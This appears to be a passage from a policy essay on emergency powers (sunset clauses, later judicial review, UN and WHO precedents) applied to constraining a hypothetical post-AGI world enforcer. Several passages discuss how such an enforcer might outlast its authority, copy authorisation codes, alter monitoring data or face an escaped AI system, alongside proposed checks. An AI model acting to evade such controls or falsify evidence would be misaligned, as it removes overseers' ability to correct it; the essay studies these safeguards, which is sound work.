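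This argument is convincing for a statute, which the legislature can amend the day after passing it. It is less convincing for a constitution, because a panicking majority cannot change one alone. Gerkrath similarly prefers constitutional emergency clauses because shifting majorities cannot change them. Vermeule's dilemma also treats panic as constant, but Ackerman's higher thresholds apply months after the attack, when more legislators may be willing to enforce a rule they would have broken in the first week.

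A treaty for a world enforcer would be harder to amend than a statute, so Vermeule's objection would have less force there. But the rising majority would create a new problem. On a council of 20 states, an 80 per cent rule needs 16 votes, so any five states could end an emergency. A government building a forbidden weapon would have a strong reason to recruit four others, and Baruch's complaint about the veto would then apply, though slightly less strongly. Founders could reduce the risk by barring the state under suspicion from voting, though its allies could still vote.

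### An authority that expires

An expiry date can also apply to a whole institution. Forethought suggests a time limit for its interim AGI consortium, whose members would bind themselves to renegotiate the structure after a set number of years. Designing a world government for after AGI is very hard, and Forethought expects people to do it much better with more thought and help from advanced AI.

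Its proposed voting rules make the renegotiation more important. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The shares would be weighted so that small countries do not get far more votes per person than large ones. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very disproportionate over time. Renegotiation could correct them, but the countries whose shares had become too large would have the most reason to refuse.

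Forethought cites Intelsat, the international body that ran the first commercial communications satellites, as a precedent. It began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave Comsat, an American company, about 61 per cent of the votes and the management of the system. The members aimed to have permanent arrangements by the start of 1970, but these took effect in February 1973. The permanent arrangements capped any member's vote at 40 per cent and took the management away from Comsat over the following years.

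This is encouraging because the dominant member did give up control. But the interim agreements stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so missing the deadline did not shut anything down. The United States also needed its partners, because an international call requires a ground station at each end and it did not own the one at the other end. European countries could also threaten to launch their own satellites. A project that could automate most of the economy and block its rivals would need far less from its partners, and they would have less to offer it in a renegotiation.

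### What would actually lapse

A sunset clause ends a legal permission but does not take back what the holder gained by using it. The criminologist Misael Rivas points out in Canal 12's *Régimen de excepción* (2026) that if El Salvador's state of exception ended, detainees would still face trial rather than automatically go free. The country's Congress had also made gang membership a crime punishable by 20 to 40 years in prison, and that law has no 30-day limit. When the American surveillance provision lapsed in 2020, the FBI could still use it for investigations that had already begun.

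After its authority expired, a world enforcer would still have its weapons, monitoring data and AI models. The founders could order it to delete the data and hand over the models, but it could keep copies, and outsiders would find it hard to verify a deletion. Its legal powers would return to governments, but it could still overpower them.

For an expiry date to have a practical effect, some of the enforcer's capability would have to expire too. Its machines could be built to stop working without a new authorisation code each month, with several governments each holding part of the code. Outsiders could also control the supply of chips or spare parts that wear out. The machines would then stop if nobody acted, and the burden would fall on whoever wanted them to keep running. The method fails if the enforcer can copy the code or make its own chips, so founders would have to test for both before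 relying on it.

If the enforcer shut down automatically on its expiry date, nothing would protect the world from the catastrophes it exists to prevent. States voting on renewal would know this and would probably renew almost anything. The Social Democrats let Brüning's decrees stand for a similar reason. The founders should therefore make the alternative to renewal tolerable. After the expiry date, the enforcer might be limited to a few holding actions, or command of its forces might be divided among several groups of states. A council could then refuse renewal without risking human survival.

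### When expiry has worked

In the cases where an expiry date did end a power, the people who had to renew it did not depend on the holder. Rival parties in 1923 and two quarrelling chambers in 2020 could each refuse. They could also accept the consequences of refusing, either because the threat had visibly passed, as with swine flu, or because ordinary law could handle what remained. It helped when outsiders knew how the government had used the power, as Americans did by 2015. The holder also had to have no other legal power that would do the same job, which is the condition that most often failed in the United States.

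A world enforcer could meet the first of these conditions only if its renewal council controlled something the enforcer needed. The end of a threat is less likely to be visible, since it is harder to tell when a hidden laboratory or a copied AI system is gone than when a flu season is over. The council therefore needs independent monitoring data more for renewal votes than for approving a raid, because renewal votes leave time to read it.

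Researchers could get better evidence on countries by following every emergency law, with or without a sunset clause, for ten years after it passed to see whether it lapsed, continued or reappeared under another name. They would need to compare laws from similar crises, because legislators may put expiry dates mostly on laws they expect to drop anyway. The most useful comparison would be between cases where the people deciding on renewal depended on whoever held the powers and cases where they did not.

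Such a study could not show whether a particular enforcer would stop on its expiry date. Founders could find out with a drill. While states could still resist the enforcer, the founders would withhold renewal for a day without warning and check whether its machines stood down, its staff lost access to the data and the fallback took over. They would have to repeat the drill after each large increase in its abilities, since an enforcer that once had to stop might later be able to continue without renewal.

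## Whether review after the fact restrains those who acted

An expiry date can end an emergency power, but it does nothing about what the holder did while the power lasted. Courts, legislatures and inquiries can later undo those acts, compensate the people harmed, or deter other officials from doing the same. Past reviews have often produced some compensation, sometimes decades late, but there is much less evidence that they deterred anyone.

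### What later review can do

A court can undo an emergency measure by freeing a detainee, returning property or cancelling an order, but only if the harm is reversible. Compensation can cover irreversible harm, and a government can owe it even for a lawful and sensible act.

Deterrence works before the harm happens, because it depends on what an official expects. Suppose an official would gain *G* from an abuse. Reviewers would find against her with probability *f* and impose a penalty *P*, and there is a probability *s* that they will still have the power to impose it. If she weighs only these things, review deters her when

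*s·f·P* > *G*

If the penalty is ten times the gain and reviewers find fault half the time, *s*, the chance that someone will be able to impose the penalty, has to be above 0.2 to deter an official. A harsher penalty can make up for lenient reviewers, but no penalty can deter an official who is sure that nobody will be able to impose it.

Delays in real cases vary enormously.

| Emergency action | Ruling against the government | Delay | What the victims got |
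|---|---|---|---|
| Military trial of Lambdin Milligan, 1864 | US Supreme Court, 1866 | 18 months | Release, and later five dollars in damages |
| Removal of Japanese Americans, 1942 | Federal court in California, 1983 | 41 years | An apology and $20,000 for each survivor, under a 1988 law |
| Destruction of Burmah Oil's installations, 1942 | House of Lords, 1964 | 22 years | Nothing, because Parliament cancelled the debt |
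| Canada's emergency, February 2022 | Federal Court, January 2024 | 23 months | Rulings in their favour, now under appeal |
| US emergency tariffs, February 2025 | Trade court, May 2025, and Supreme Court, February 2026 | 4 and 12 months | Refunds for importers, partly in dispute |

### Canada's built-in review

In early 2022, protesters against Covid-19 rules blocked central Ottawa with lorries and closed several border crossings. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. The government banned some assemblies and told banks to freeze the assets of people involved, as CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) describes.

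The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) contains several of the checks discussed so far. A public order emergency expires after 30 days unless the government continues it. The government must ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration, and if either refuses, the emergency ends at once. The government must set up an inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end, and the inquiry must report within 360 days of the same date. When the government declared an emergency in 2022, the House of Commons confirmed it by 185 votes to 151 (House of Commons of Canada, 2022). The government ended the emergency after nine days, before the Senate had voted.

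The inquiry, the Public Order Emergency Commission (2023), collected about 85,000 documents and heard 76 witnesses, including the prime minister and seven cabinet ministers. It reported one day before its deadline. The judge who led it, Paul Rouleau, concluded that the government had met the legal threshold. But he did not find the factual basis "overwhelming" and said that reasonable, informed people could disagree with him, according to CPAC's *The Commission's Report*.

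The Federal Court ruled against the government in January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in *2026 FCA 6* (2026). The appeal judges held that the government had lacked reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency or a threat to national security. They also found that its measures had infringed free expression and the right against unreasonable searches.

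Much of the case depended on a missing security assessment. The Canadian security service had advised that the Ottawa blockade did not threaten the country's security. On the day of the declaration, the most senior civil servant asked for another assessment, and the prime minister was promised one in a memorandum, but nobody wrote it. The judges said ministers could disagree with the security service, but held the missing assessment against them. These details come from Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), whose author helped one of the challengers' legal teams.

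The government tried to keep evidence from the inquiry out of court. It argued that the formal decision-maker was the Governor General, acting on the cabinet's advice, and that the judges should see only what had been put to her. The judges rejected this as a fiction. As a result, the courts could use evidence from the inquiry against the government, even though the inquiry had cleared it. Founders of a world enforcer could copy this by requiring an inquiry after every emergency action and letting a separate court use the evidence from that inquiry.

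On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists filing dates up to May 2027 but no hearing date, so a final ruling will come more than five years after the emergency.

It is hard to say whether the prospect of later review restrained anyone. Canada's government may have ended the emergency quickly because it expected a Senate vote and an inquiry, but the police had also cleared the blockades by then. The Emergencies Act protects officials who acted in good faith from lawsuits, although the state remains liable and must pay reasonable compensation. Bronwyn Eyre, who supports the challengers, writes in *Trudeau's ultimate overreach* that nobody responsible will go to jail or face other sanctions, but she hopes that a Supreme Court ruling would make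 politicians "think twice".

Governments can also avoid a ruling by ending a measure before the court decides. Canada dropped its Covid-19 vaccine rule for travellers in June 2022, a few days after lawyers cross-examined witnesses in two challenges to it. Western Standard's *Supreme Court refuses to hear appeals by Peckford and Bernier* reports that the Federal Court then dismissed both cases as moot, meaning that a ruling would have no practical effect. The challengers pointed out that the transport minister had threatened to bring the rule back. Judges have some choice about whether to rule in such cases, since they heard the convoy cases long after that emergency had ended. A world enforcer's treaty could require a ruling every time.

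### Korematsu and the burned report

In February 1942, President Roosevelt authorised the US army to exclude people from military areas. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and held them in camps. Fred Korematsu, who was born in California, refused to leave, and a court convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three on 18 December 1944, largely because it accepted the army's judgement of the danger. The army had announced the day before that it would lift the exclusion.

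When the Supreme Court decided Korematsu v. United States in 1944, the justices did not know how weak the evidence was. General John DeWitt, who ordered the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, had claimed in his official report that people on the coast were signalling to Japanese ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission, which monitored radio broadcasts, had found no support for this. Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote to warn the Court, but their superiors had it weakened until it gave no clear warning.

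The War Department had also changed DeWitt's report. The original said that no amount of time would have let the army separate loyal people from disloyal ones. The revised version said there had not been enough time to do so, and officials burned copies of the original. The researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found a surviving copy about 40 years later, and the legal historian Peter Irons found the lawyers' protests. Korematsu's lawyers used this evidence to reopen the case, and a federal judge threw out his conviction in November 1983.

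In 1988 Congress apologised and granted $20,000 to each surviving detainee. More than 80,000 people received the money, but many detainees had already died. The officials responsible suffered very little. Karl Bendetsen, who helped design the removal, became Under Secretary of the Army in 1952. No American government has since detained citizens en masse for their ancestry, and shame over the camps may be one reason.

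A court that approves an abuse can also do more harm than one that does not rule on it. Justice Robert Jackson argued in his 1944 Korematsu dissent that a military order lasts only as long as the emergency, while a precedent that justifies it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials. The Supreme Court did not formally disown the Korematsu ruling until 2018, in a judgment that upheld President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

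### Tariffs under an emergency statute

From February 2025, Trump used a 1977 emergency statute to impose tariffs, including a baseline of 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner and as much as 145 per cent on some Chinese goods. A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May and an appeals court agreed in August. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, which belongs to Congress (Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). The government kept collecting the tariffs during the appeals, for almost nine months after it first lost in court.

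Refunds of the IEEPA tariffs have been slow, even though money is unusually easy to give back. National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds* reports the government's estimate that about $166 billion is owed to more than 330,000 importers. By late October the customs agency had validated claims worth nearly $138 billion, though it had not necessarily paid them. The government is appealing an order that covers importers who did not sue. Shoppers who paid higher prices are in a weaker position, because the refunds go to importers. The Cato Institute, which opposed the tariffs, estimates that they cost each American household $1,000 in 2025.

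The government obeyed the Supreme Court and stopped collecting these tariffs, but the ruling did not deter Trump from replacing them under the Trade Act. In May 2026 the trade court ruled against the first replacement, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*. The appeals court suspended that ruling, and the replacement stayed in force until it expired. An official who expects this can finish a short emergency measure before any judgment takes effect. The refunds also come out of public funds, so they cost the people who imposed the tariffs nothing personally.

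### Forgiveness by statute

British parliaments have often passed indemnity acts, which protect officials from the legal consequences of what they did in an emergency. Suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine a detention, delayed prisoners' remedies but did not make unlawful arrests lawful. Officials could be sued once the suspension ended, so Parliament passed indemnity acts, for example in 1801 and 1818.

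The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey approved of this arrangement. He thought an official could expect forgiveness for arresting a suspect in good faith, but could not count on it if he had been cruel. Gross's model of openly breaking the law relies on the same uncertainty.

If legislatures forgive too readily, officials can expect to escape punishment. During the Irish rising of 1798, a sheriff named Thomas Judkin-Fitzgerald had a teacher, Bernard Wright, flogged over a harmless note in French. Wright sued and won £500, because Ireland's indemnity act did not protect an official who had acted without proper inquiry. The Irish parliament then passed a broader act, and Judkin-Fitzgerald later became a baronet. Other officials who saw this would have had little reason to fear being sued.

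Parliament can also cancel compensation. In 1942 British forces blew up Burmah Oil's installations near Rangoon so that the advancing Japanese army could not use them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1964 that the destruction was lawful but that the government had to pay for it. In 1965 Parliament passed the War Damage Act, which abolished the right to payment retroactively, so the company got nothing.

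### Why courts defer and then recover

During a crisis, judges have less information than the government and do not want to be blamed for an attack. They may also fear that the government will ignore them. In 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that President Lincoln could not suspend habeas corpus on his own, and Lincoln kept suspending it. After the war the Supreme Court freed Milligan, a civilian whom a military commission had sentenced to death. It said that during the war "the temper of the times did not allow that calmness in deliberation". Judges take much less risk when they rule after the danger has passed, but by then the ruling is much less useful to the people the government has already harmed.

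Posner and Vermeule, who want judges to defer because the executive knows more, could reply that a later ruling does not refute them, because reviewers already know that the feared attack never came, which makes the government's fear look foolish. Canadian government lawyers made a similar complaint about hindsight, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada*. To avoid this problem, the appeal court asked whether ministers had reasonable grounds for their belief at the time, not whether the threat was real.

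Korematsu's case and the Canadian one weaken the argument that judges should defer to the executive because it knows more. The FBI doubted DeWitt's story and the Canadian security service saw no threat to national security, so officials with relevant expertise disagreed with those who made the decision. The judges who deferred to "the executive" in 1944 deferred to the less reliable part of it. This suggests a modest rule that the government must show the court any internal assessment that contradicts its case, which would not require judges to assess threats themselves.

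But these cases became famous because the government's reasons were later discredited. Cases in which secret information justified a harsh measure may stay secret. Researchers could test the claim better by taking a random sample of emergency measures that courts upheld, opening the files after 30 years, and counting how often the stated grounds were true.

### A wrongly destroyed laboratory

Suppose a world enforcer detects signs of a forbidden pathogen and destroys a laboratory overnight, killing several people. The laboratory was working on a vaccine. Later review can fail here because nobody can undo the strike, the enforcer controls the evidence, or the strike changes who does the reviewing.

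A court could order the enforcer to rebuild the laboratory, but not to bring back the dead or recover unique samples. For those losses, review can offer only compensation and deterrence. The enforcer or its member states might cancel the compensation, as Parliament did to Burmah Oil. To prevent this, founders could require the enforcer to deposit money in advance with a body it does not control, which could pay victims without deciding who was at fault, much as the Canadian statute provides.

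Payments alone would probably not deter a rich enforcer. Punishing its officials might, but fear of prison could also make an honest commander hesitate while a real pathogen escapes. It seems sensible to punish only those who lied, hid evidence or ignored a warning, and to treat honest mistakes as reasons to change the rules.

Evidence is a harder problem, because the strike would destroy the laboratory's freezers and notebooks and perhaps kill the witnesses. Reviewers would be left with the enforcer's own monitoring data. If the enforcer altered it, they could be misled as the Supreme Court was in 1944, and might need luck like the surviving copy of DeWitt's report to find out. An independent body that received the data as it came in would have a copy from before the strike, and its investigators could inspect the site before anyone clears it. A tribunal could also hold missing evidence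 against the enforcer, as the Canadian judges did with the unwritten assessment. This rule should cover only evidence that the enforcer could have saved, or the tribunal would condemn an honest enforcer whose proof was destroyed in the strike.

In the worst case, a strike on a laboratory helps the enforcer choose or frighten its judges. The laboratory might belong to a state on the reviewing council, and the strike might persuade that state to keep quiet. The laboratory might also have been the only place developing a defence against the enforcer's own weapons. By the time a German court ruled on Prussia in 1932, the commissioners had already replaced many officials, and South Korean judges could sentence Yoon only because his martial law had failed.

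A strike like this lowers *s* in the inequality above, so the abuse reduces the expected punishment for it. Founders could fix the panel for each case as it stood on the day before the strike, and pay and guard its members separately. This would stop the enforcer from gaining a friendlier panel, but it would not stop a strong enough enforcer from ignoring the panel. To prevent that, the reviewers or their allies would still need to control the enforcer's chips or authorisation codes after the strike.

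## How international bodies have used emergency powers

Two international bodies have used emergency powers over most of the world. The United Nations Security Council can bind every UN member state when it finds a threat to peace, and the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a global health emergency. In a crisis, each has claimed powers that its rules did not clearly give it. Some of those powers became permanent, while others drew so much opposition that the bodies had to accept limits on them.

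### The Security Council's emergency clause

Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the UN's founding treaty, comes close to being an emergency constitution, although Kreuder-Sonnen notes that neither governments nor scholars treat it as one. Under Article 39, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, none of which the Charter defines. Article 40 lets the Council start with provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to keep the situation from getting worse. It can then order sanctions under Article 41 or use force under Article 42.

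A decision of the UN Security Council needs nine of the 15 members' votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The Council decides by itself that there is an emergency, what to do about it and when it has ended. Schmitt gave these three powers to a single sovereign. The veto divides them among five governments, but it also lets each of the five block action against itself, as Baruch complained.

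In 1950 the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, tried to get around the Security Council veto by passing the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which lets it meet within 24 hours if the Council is deadlocked. *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, 2022) notes that some members objected that the UN Charter did not provide for this. The route is fast, but the Assembly can only make recommendations, which are not legally binding.

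The UN Charter sets no expiry date for Chapter VII measures. Unless a resolution includes one, its measures last until the Security Council votes to end them, and any permanent member can veto that vote. If a resolution does include an expiry date, any permanent member can end the measures by vetoing their renewal. The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date and remain in force. The panel of experts that monitored them did have one, and it closed in 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal. An expiry date would work better for a world enforcer if no state could veto either the renewal or the ending of a measure.

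### Laws for every country

Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 without public debate. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets, tighten border controls and share intelligence. Until then, people had seen the Council's role as similar to a police force's, dealing with particular conflicts. Resolution 1373 worked like a law because it applied to all states, named no particular situation and had no end date.

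States normally choose which treaties to join. Much of Resolution 1373 came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which the Security Council made binding on all UN members even though only a minority had joined it by September 2001. Few governments objected at the time. Andrés Franco, a Colombian diplomat whose country was then on the Council, later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" Several international lawyers concluded that the Council had exceeded its authority, while the permanent members maintained that Chapter VII of the UN Charter allowed the resolution.

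The United States drafted most of the resolution and already had laws that met its terms, so it did not have to change them. Some weaker democracies tightened their security laws at the expense of constitutional rights. Governments in some smaller developing countries used the resolution against their domestic opponents. A world enforcer could cause similar harm without abusing anyone itself if it ordered governments to suppress a threat and let them decide who counted as one.

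In 2004 the Council used Resolution 1373 as a precedent for Resolution 1540, which ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. This time, states including Brazil, India and Pakistan openly opposed the measure. Critics argued that the Charter gave the Council no power to legislate, and that one body should not both write the rules and enforce them. The permanent members made a few changes to the wording and passed it. When the Council adopted Resolution 2178 on foreign terrorist fighters in 2014, few people outside universities objected.

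The critics may have gone quiet partly because the Council did little to enforce Resolution 1540. The political scientist Monika Heupel examines the committee that oversees the resolution in an essay in *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021). The committee asked states for the kind of reports they already sent to other UN bodies, and put governments in touch with organisations that could help them comply. It involved sceptical academics in its reviews. It also did not punish states that deliberately failed to comply. Reports were due after six months, but some states had still not sent one years later.

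Kreuder-Sonnen regards the Council's power to make laws as permanent. Heupel is more cautious because the Council has used it on only three subjects, and quarrels among the permanent members now make another use unlikely. Both could be right, since a power can last for decades with little use. But the way Resolution 1540 won acceptance is a poor guide to how states would treat a world enforcer, because an enforcer could not ignore violations of a ban on engineered pathogens for years and still do its job. If it enforced the ban strictly, opposition would probably persist.

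### The blacklists and the Kadi case

After the 2001 attacks, the Council also greatly expanded a list of people it suspected of links to al-Qaida. A committee of Council members chose the names. Every state had to freeze the assets of anyone on the list and refuse them entry, and the people listed had no court in which to challenge the Council's decision. In 2009 a Canadian court compared the system to Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which a man never learns what he is accused of.

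The UN Security Council's sanctions committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets, and he sued. In September 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze on his assets because the EU had not shown him the evidence or given him a hearing. The court had no authority over the Security Council and ruled only on the EU law that carried out the Council's order. But if European governments had to release the money, the order would no longer work in Europe.

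In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal from the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, where one government could block a removal. Since 2011, a name comes off after 60 days if the Ombudsperson recommends it, unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012, 11 years after listing him.

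Under these reforms, the Ombudsperson handles only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, and the Council can still add people without a hearing. But the reforms are one of the clearest cases of outsiders making a global body soften an emergency power. The outsiders succeeded even though the United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep it.

### The WHO and SARS

In November 2002 a deadly new form of pneumonia, later called SARS, appeared in China. The international health regulations of 1969 covered only a few diseases, such as cholera and yellow fever, and SARS was not among them. They also allowed the WHO to publish only information that the affected government had approved. China at first denied the outbreak and held back information, as the rules entitled it to do.

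During the SARS outbreak, the WHO's staff used unofficial reports to follow the disease, criticised China publicly and, from April 2003, advised travellers to avoid badly affected places. The warnings eventually covered ten areas in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. No member state had authorised them. Some of the affected governments protested, but they also worked to meet the WHO's conditions for lifting the warnings, because losing visitors was expensive. A Washington Post report, quoted by Kreuder-Sonnen, said that the WHO "gave orders that no one wanted to be the first to disobey".

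The WHO contained SARS within months, after it had infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Governments had made little progress in negotiating new regulations since the 1990s, and they now modeled them on the response to SARS. The regulations they adopted in 2005 let the WHO's director-general declare a "public health emergency of international concern" even if the affected state objects. The director-general can then recommend measures to every country. An emergency committee advises, but the director-general chooses its members from a list of experts and makes the final decision.

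Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General both declares the emergency and recommends the measures, two roles that Rossiter considered it essential to separate. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest in *WHO decides on the exception?* (2014) that a body of member states could declare the emergency and leave only the measures to the WHO's staff.

### Swine flu and Ebola

The WHO first used its new power in April 2009, against swine flu. In early May it removed from its website the statement that a pandemic causes enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses, which left geographical spread as the test for a pandemic. In June it declared a pandemic, although the disease was no more severe than ordinary seasonal flu.

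The declaration had consequences that the WHO could not have ordered. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report that 22 European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccines if a pandemic occurred. The declaration directly triggered 11 of these contracts, and governments had to buy large amounts of vaccine they never used. Automatic penalties, like those Baruch proposed for atomic violations, would also take effect as soon as a violation was declared, which would avoid delay but leave no time to correct a mistaken declaration.

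The WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret, apart from the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. When it published the names in August 2010, it emerged that many members had close ties to drug companies that had profited. An inquiry by the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, was highly critical. The WHO's own review found no direct evidence that industry had influenced its decisions, but criticised the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest. The WHO's member states endorsed that review and did not take away the director-general's power to declare an emergency.

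Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen call this an "emergency trap". Once a body has emergency powers, it can more easily treat the next problem as an emergency and has more reason to do so. The WHO's slow response to Ebola in West Africa complicates their argument. It knew about the outbreak in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August. Leaked emails show that senior officials saw a declaration as a last resort. According to Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, the officials feared that the affected countries would regard it as a hostile act. The criticism over swine flu may also have made them cautious, though that is hard to prove.

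Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, traces both failures to a mismatch between expertise and politics. An epidemiologist can estimate how fast a virus will spread, but whether that justifies harming a country's trade is a political question. A body of experts that answers it may be unable to defend its decision as either science or politics. An enforcer that relied on an AI system's forecasts would face the same problem, because even a very accurate forecast would not settle how much harm to innocent people was acceptable.

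### The WHO since 2020

The WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020 and ended it in May 2023. In July 2022 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared another over mpox, although most of his committee advised against it. He ended that emergency in 2023 and declared a second one over mpox in 2024.

The director-general's recommendations are not binding. Since the new regulations took effect in 2007, the WHO has used these recommendations to advise countries against restricting travel and trade, but countries have often closed their borders anyway, which the regulations allow if a government gives a public health reason. The recommendations can also cover more than the current emergency. In April 2021, the WHO's COVID-19 recommendations included stricter regulation of markets that sell live animals. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal see this as an attempt to prevent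 future outbreaks, which is not an explicit purpose of the emergency power.

The regulations also contain a sunset clause, under which recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them. Like American presidents, the director-general decides whether to renew his or her own emergency powers. The clause has not kept emergencies short. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing it more than ten years later.

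In June 2024, World Health Organization (WHO) member states agreed to amend the International Health Regulations. The director-general can now also declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert, but the recommendations remain non-binding. The changes took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them and left the WHO in January 2026. States can leave the bodies to which they give emergency powers, and this limits the WHO more than anything in its regulations does.

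### Why some powers stay

Kreuder-Sonnen tries to explain these different outcomes in a later book, which he summarises in E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*. After a crisis, the states and officials who gained from an emergency power usually want to keep it, those who lost want to limit it, and each side tries to persuade other governments and the public. He thinks the result depends mainly on whether the power still seems proportionate. In his view, people are more likely to accept it if the threat still seems serious and if the measures seem to have worked, and less likely if it violates widely recognised individual rights.

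His theory gives roughly this picture of the UN and WHO cases.

| Power | Perceived threat | Apparent success | Main cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council laws | Stayed high | Hard to judge | States' freedom to choose their treaties | Kept and reused |
| Terrorist blacklists | Had fallen by 2006–12 | Hard to judge | Individuals' right to a hearing | Softened |
| WHO travel warnings, 2003 | High | Yes, SARS ended | States' control over information, and lost trade | Made lawful |
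| WHO response to swine flu, 2009 | High, then low | Doubtful | Money for unused vaccines | Kept, with more openness |

The first two cases make the most useful comparison. The same powerful states wanted to keep both powers, so their influence alone cannot explain why they got their way in one case and had to make concessions in the other. But Kreuder-Sonnen's "rollback" is weaker than the word suggests, because in both of these rollback cases the body kept its power and accepted better procedures.

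His book also covers two cases from the European Union, which makes six in all. That is very little evidence for a theory with three causes, which have eight possible combinations if each can be high or low. Knowing how a dispute ended also makes it easier to judge whether a threat seemed serious or a measure proportionate.

In his 2019 article, Kreuder-Sonnen gives two reasons to expect emergency powers to be harder to reverse in international bodies than within states. First, the powerful states whose consent made an emergency power possible can later block its removal, either with a veto or because the rules require near-unanimity. Second, international law is easier to stretch. If enough states support an action that breaks a rule, their support can eventually change the rule, and few courts can rule otherwise. Relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica in 1995, among others, have sued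 the UN in national courts and lost because it has legal immunity.

He chose the article's cases to show that such ratchets happen in very different organisations, and he says the cases cannot show when or how often ratchets happen. The cases also leave out crises in which no international body gained power. In a reply to the essays by Heupel and her colleagues, he and the political theorist Jonathan White point out that a crisis can weaken international bodies instead, as Europe's migration crisis and the first months of COVID-19 did.

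If the theory is right, a world enforcer's emergency powers would probably last. Engineered pathogens and dangerous AI would still seem threatening years later, and every year without a catastrophe would look like success. The enforcer's raids would violate individuals' rights, which might provoke opposition like that to the blacklists. But the raids would affect only a few people, and the enforcer could say that the evidence was too dangerous to publish.

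### When states cannot refuse

The UN and the WHO made concessions partly because, as Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen point out, international bodies mostly have no police of their own. The UN Charter provides for states to make troops available to the Security Council under special agreements, but no state ever signed one. The Council relied on national officials to freeze the assets of people on its blacklist, which is why a European court could obstruct it. A world enforcer that could freeze accounts or raid buildings itself would have less need to persuade anyone. Kreuder-Sonnen's theory might then predict what people thought of its powers but not what happened to those powers.

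The euro crisis gives some idea of how an international body behaves when a state can hardly refuse. From 2010, several eurozone countries needed loans to avoid default. The Troika, made up of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, set and monitored the conditions, which included cuts to pensions, health care and wages. In 2012, during the crisis, the EU's highest court approved the permanent bailout fund and its strict conditions. In July 2015 Greek voters rejected a set of conditions in a referendum, but about a week later their government accepted a new bailout because it had run out of money. Greece then had to let its creditors review economic legislation before its parliament passed it.

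The governments behind the Troika were democratic at home. In the same collection of essays, Koenig-Archibugi argues that Germany's government followed its own voters closely. When Greece's finance minister said that he had a mandate to oppose the loan conditions, his German counterpart replied, "It is my mandate against yours". Similarly, each government on a council that controlled a world enforcer could represent its voters faithfully, and the people in the country where the enforcer acted might still have almost no say.

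Greece regained some freedom when it no longer needed the loans, and its last programme ended in 2018. No state could escape a world enforcer's control in this way, because that control would rest on superior force.

Depending on states also has drawbacks. The WHO delayed declaring an emergency over Ebola partly for fear of offending the countries concerned. If the founders limited the enforcer to holding actions, national officials would make the arrests, freeze the assets and keep laboratories closed, and their own courts could overrule them, as the European court did in Kadi's case. But a government that was secretly building the weapon could tell its officials and courts to refuse to cooperate.

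## Whether checks can keep pace with AI

Yassin Kadi waited 11 years for the Security Council to take him off its blacklist. An enforcer facing an escaped AI system might have to act within minutes, and nobody could contest its decision nearly that fast. Its founders could try to compensate by settling most of the decision in advance, letting machines take only small, reversible steps, having other AI systems check each action as it happens, or slowing AI development so that emergencies unfold more slowly.

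### Deciding before the emergency

In *In Case of Emergency* (2009), the legal scholar Stephen Holmes disputes the idea that rules get in the way in a crisis. He describes two nurses who brought blood to a patient in urgent need and still stopped to check aloud that it was the right blood for the right person. Hospitals require such routines because people in a hurry make simple mistakes that can kill. Holmes was responding to American officials who complained after the 2001 attacks that the law constrained them. He thought legal rules could protect a government from its own panic in the same way.

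The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that emergencies leave room for thought, because people can do the thinking earlier and turn it into habit. For example, someone trained in CPR does not debate how to press on the chest. Her other examples include rural Canadian communities that agreed in advance what help they would send each other, and Switzerland, which built nuclear shelters for its whole population.

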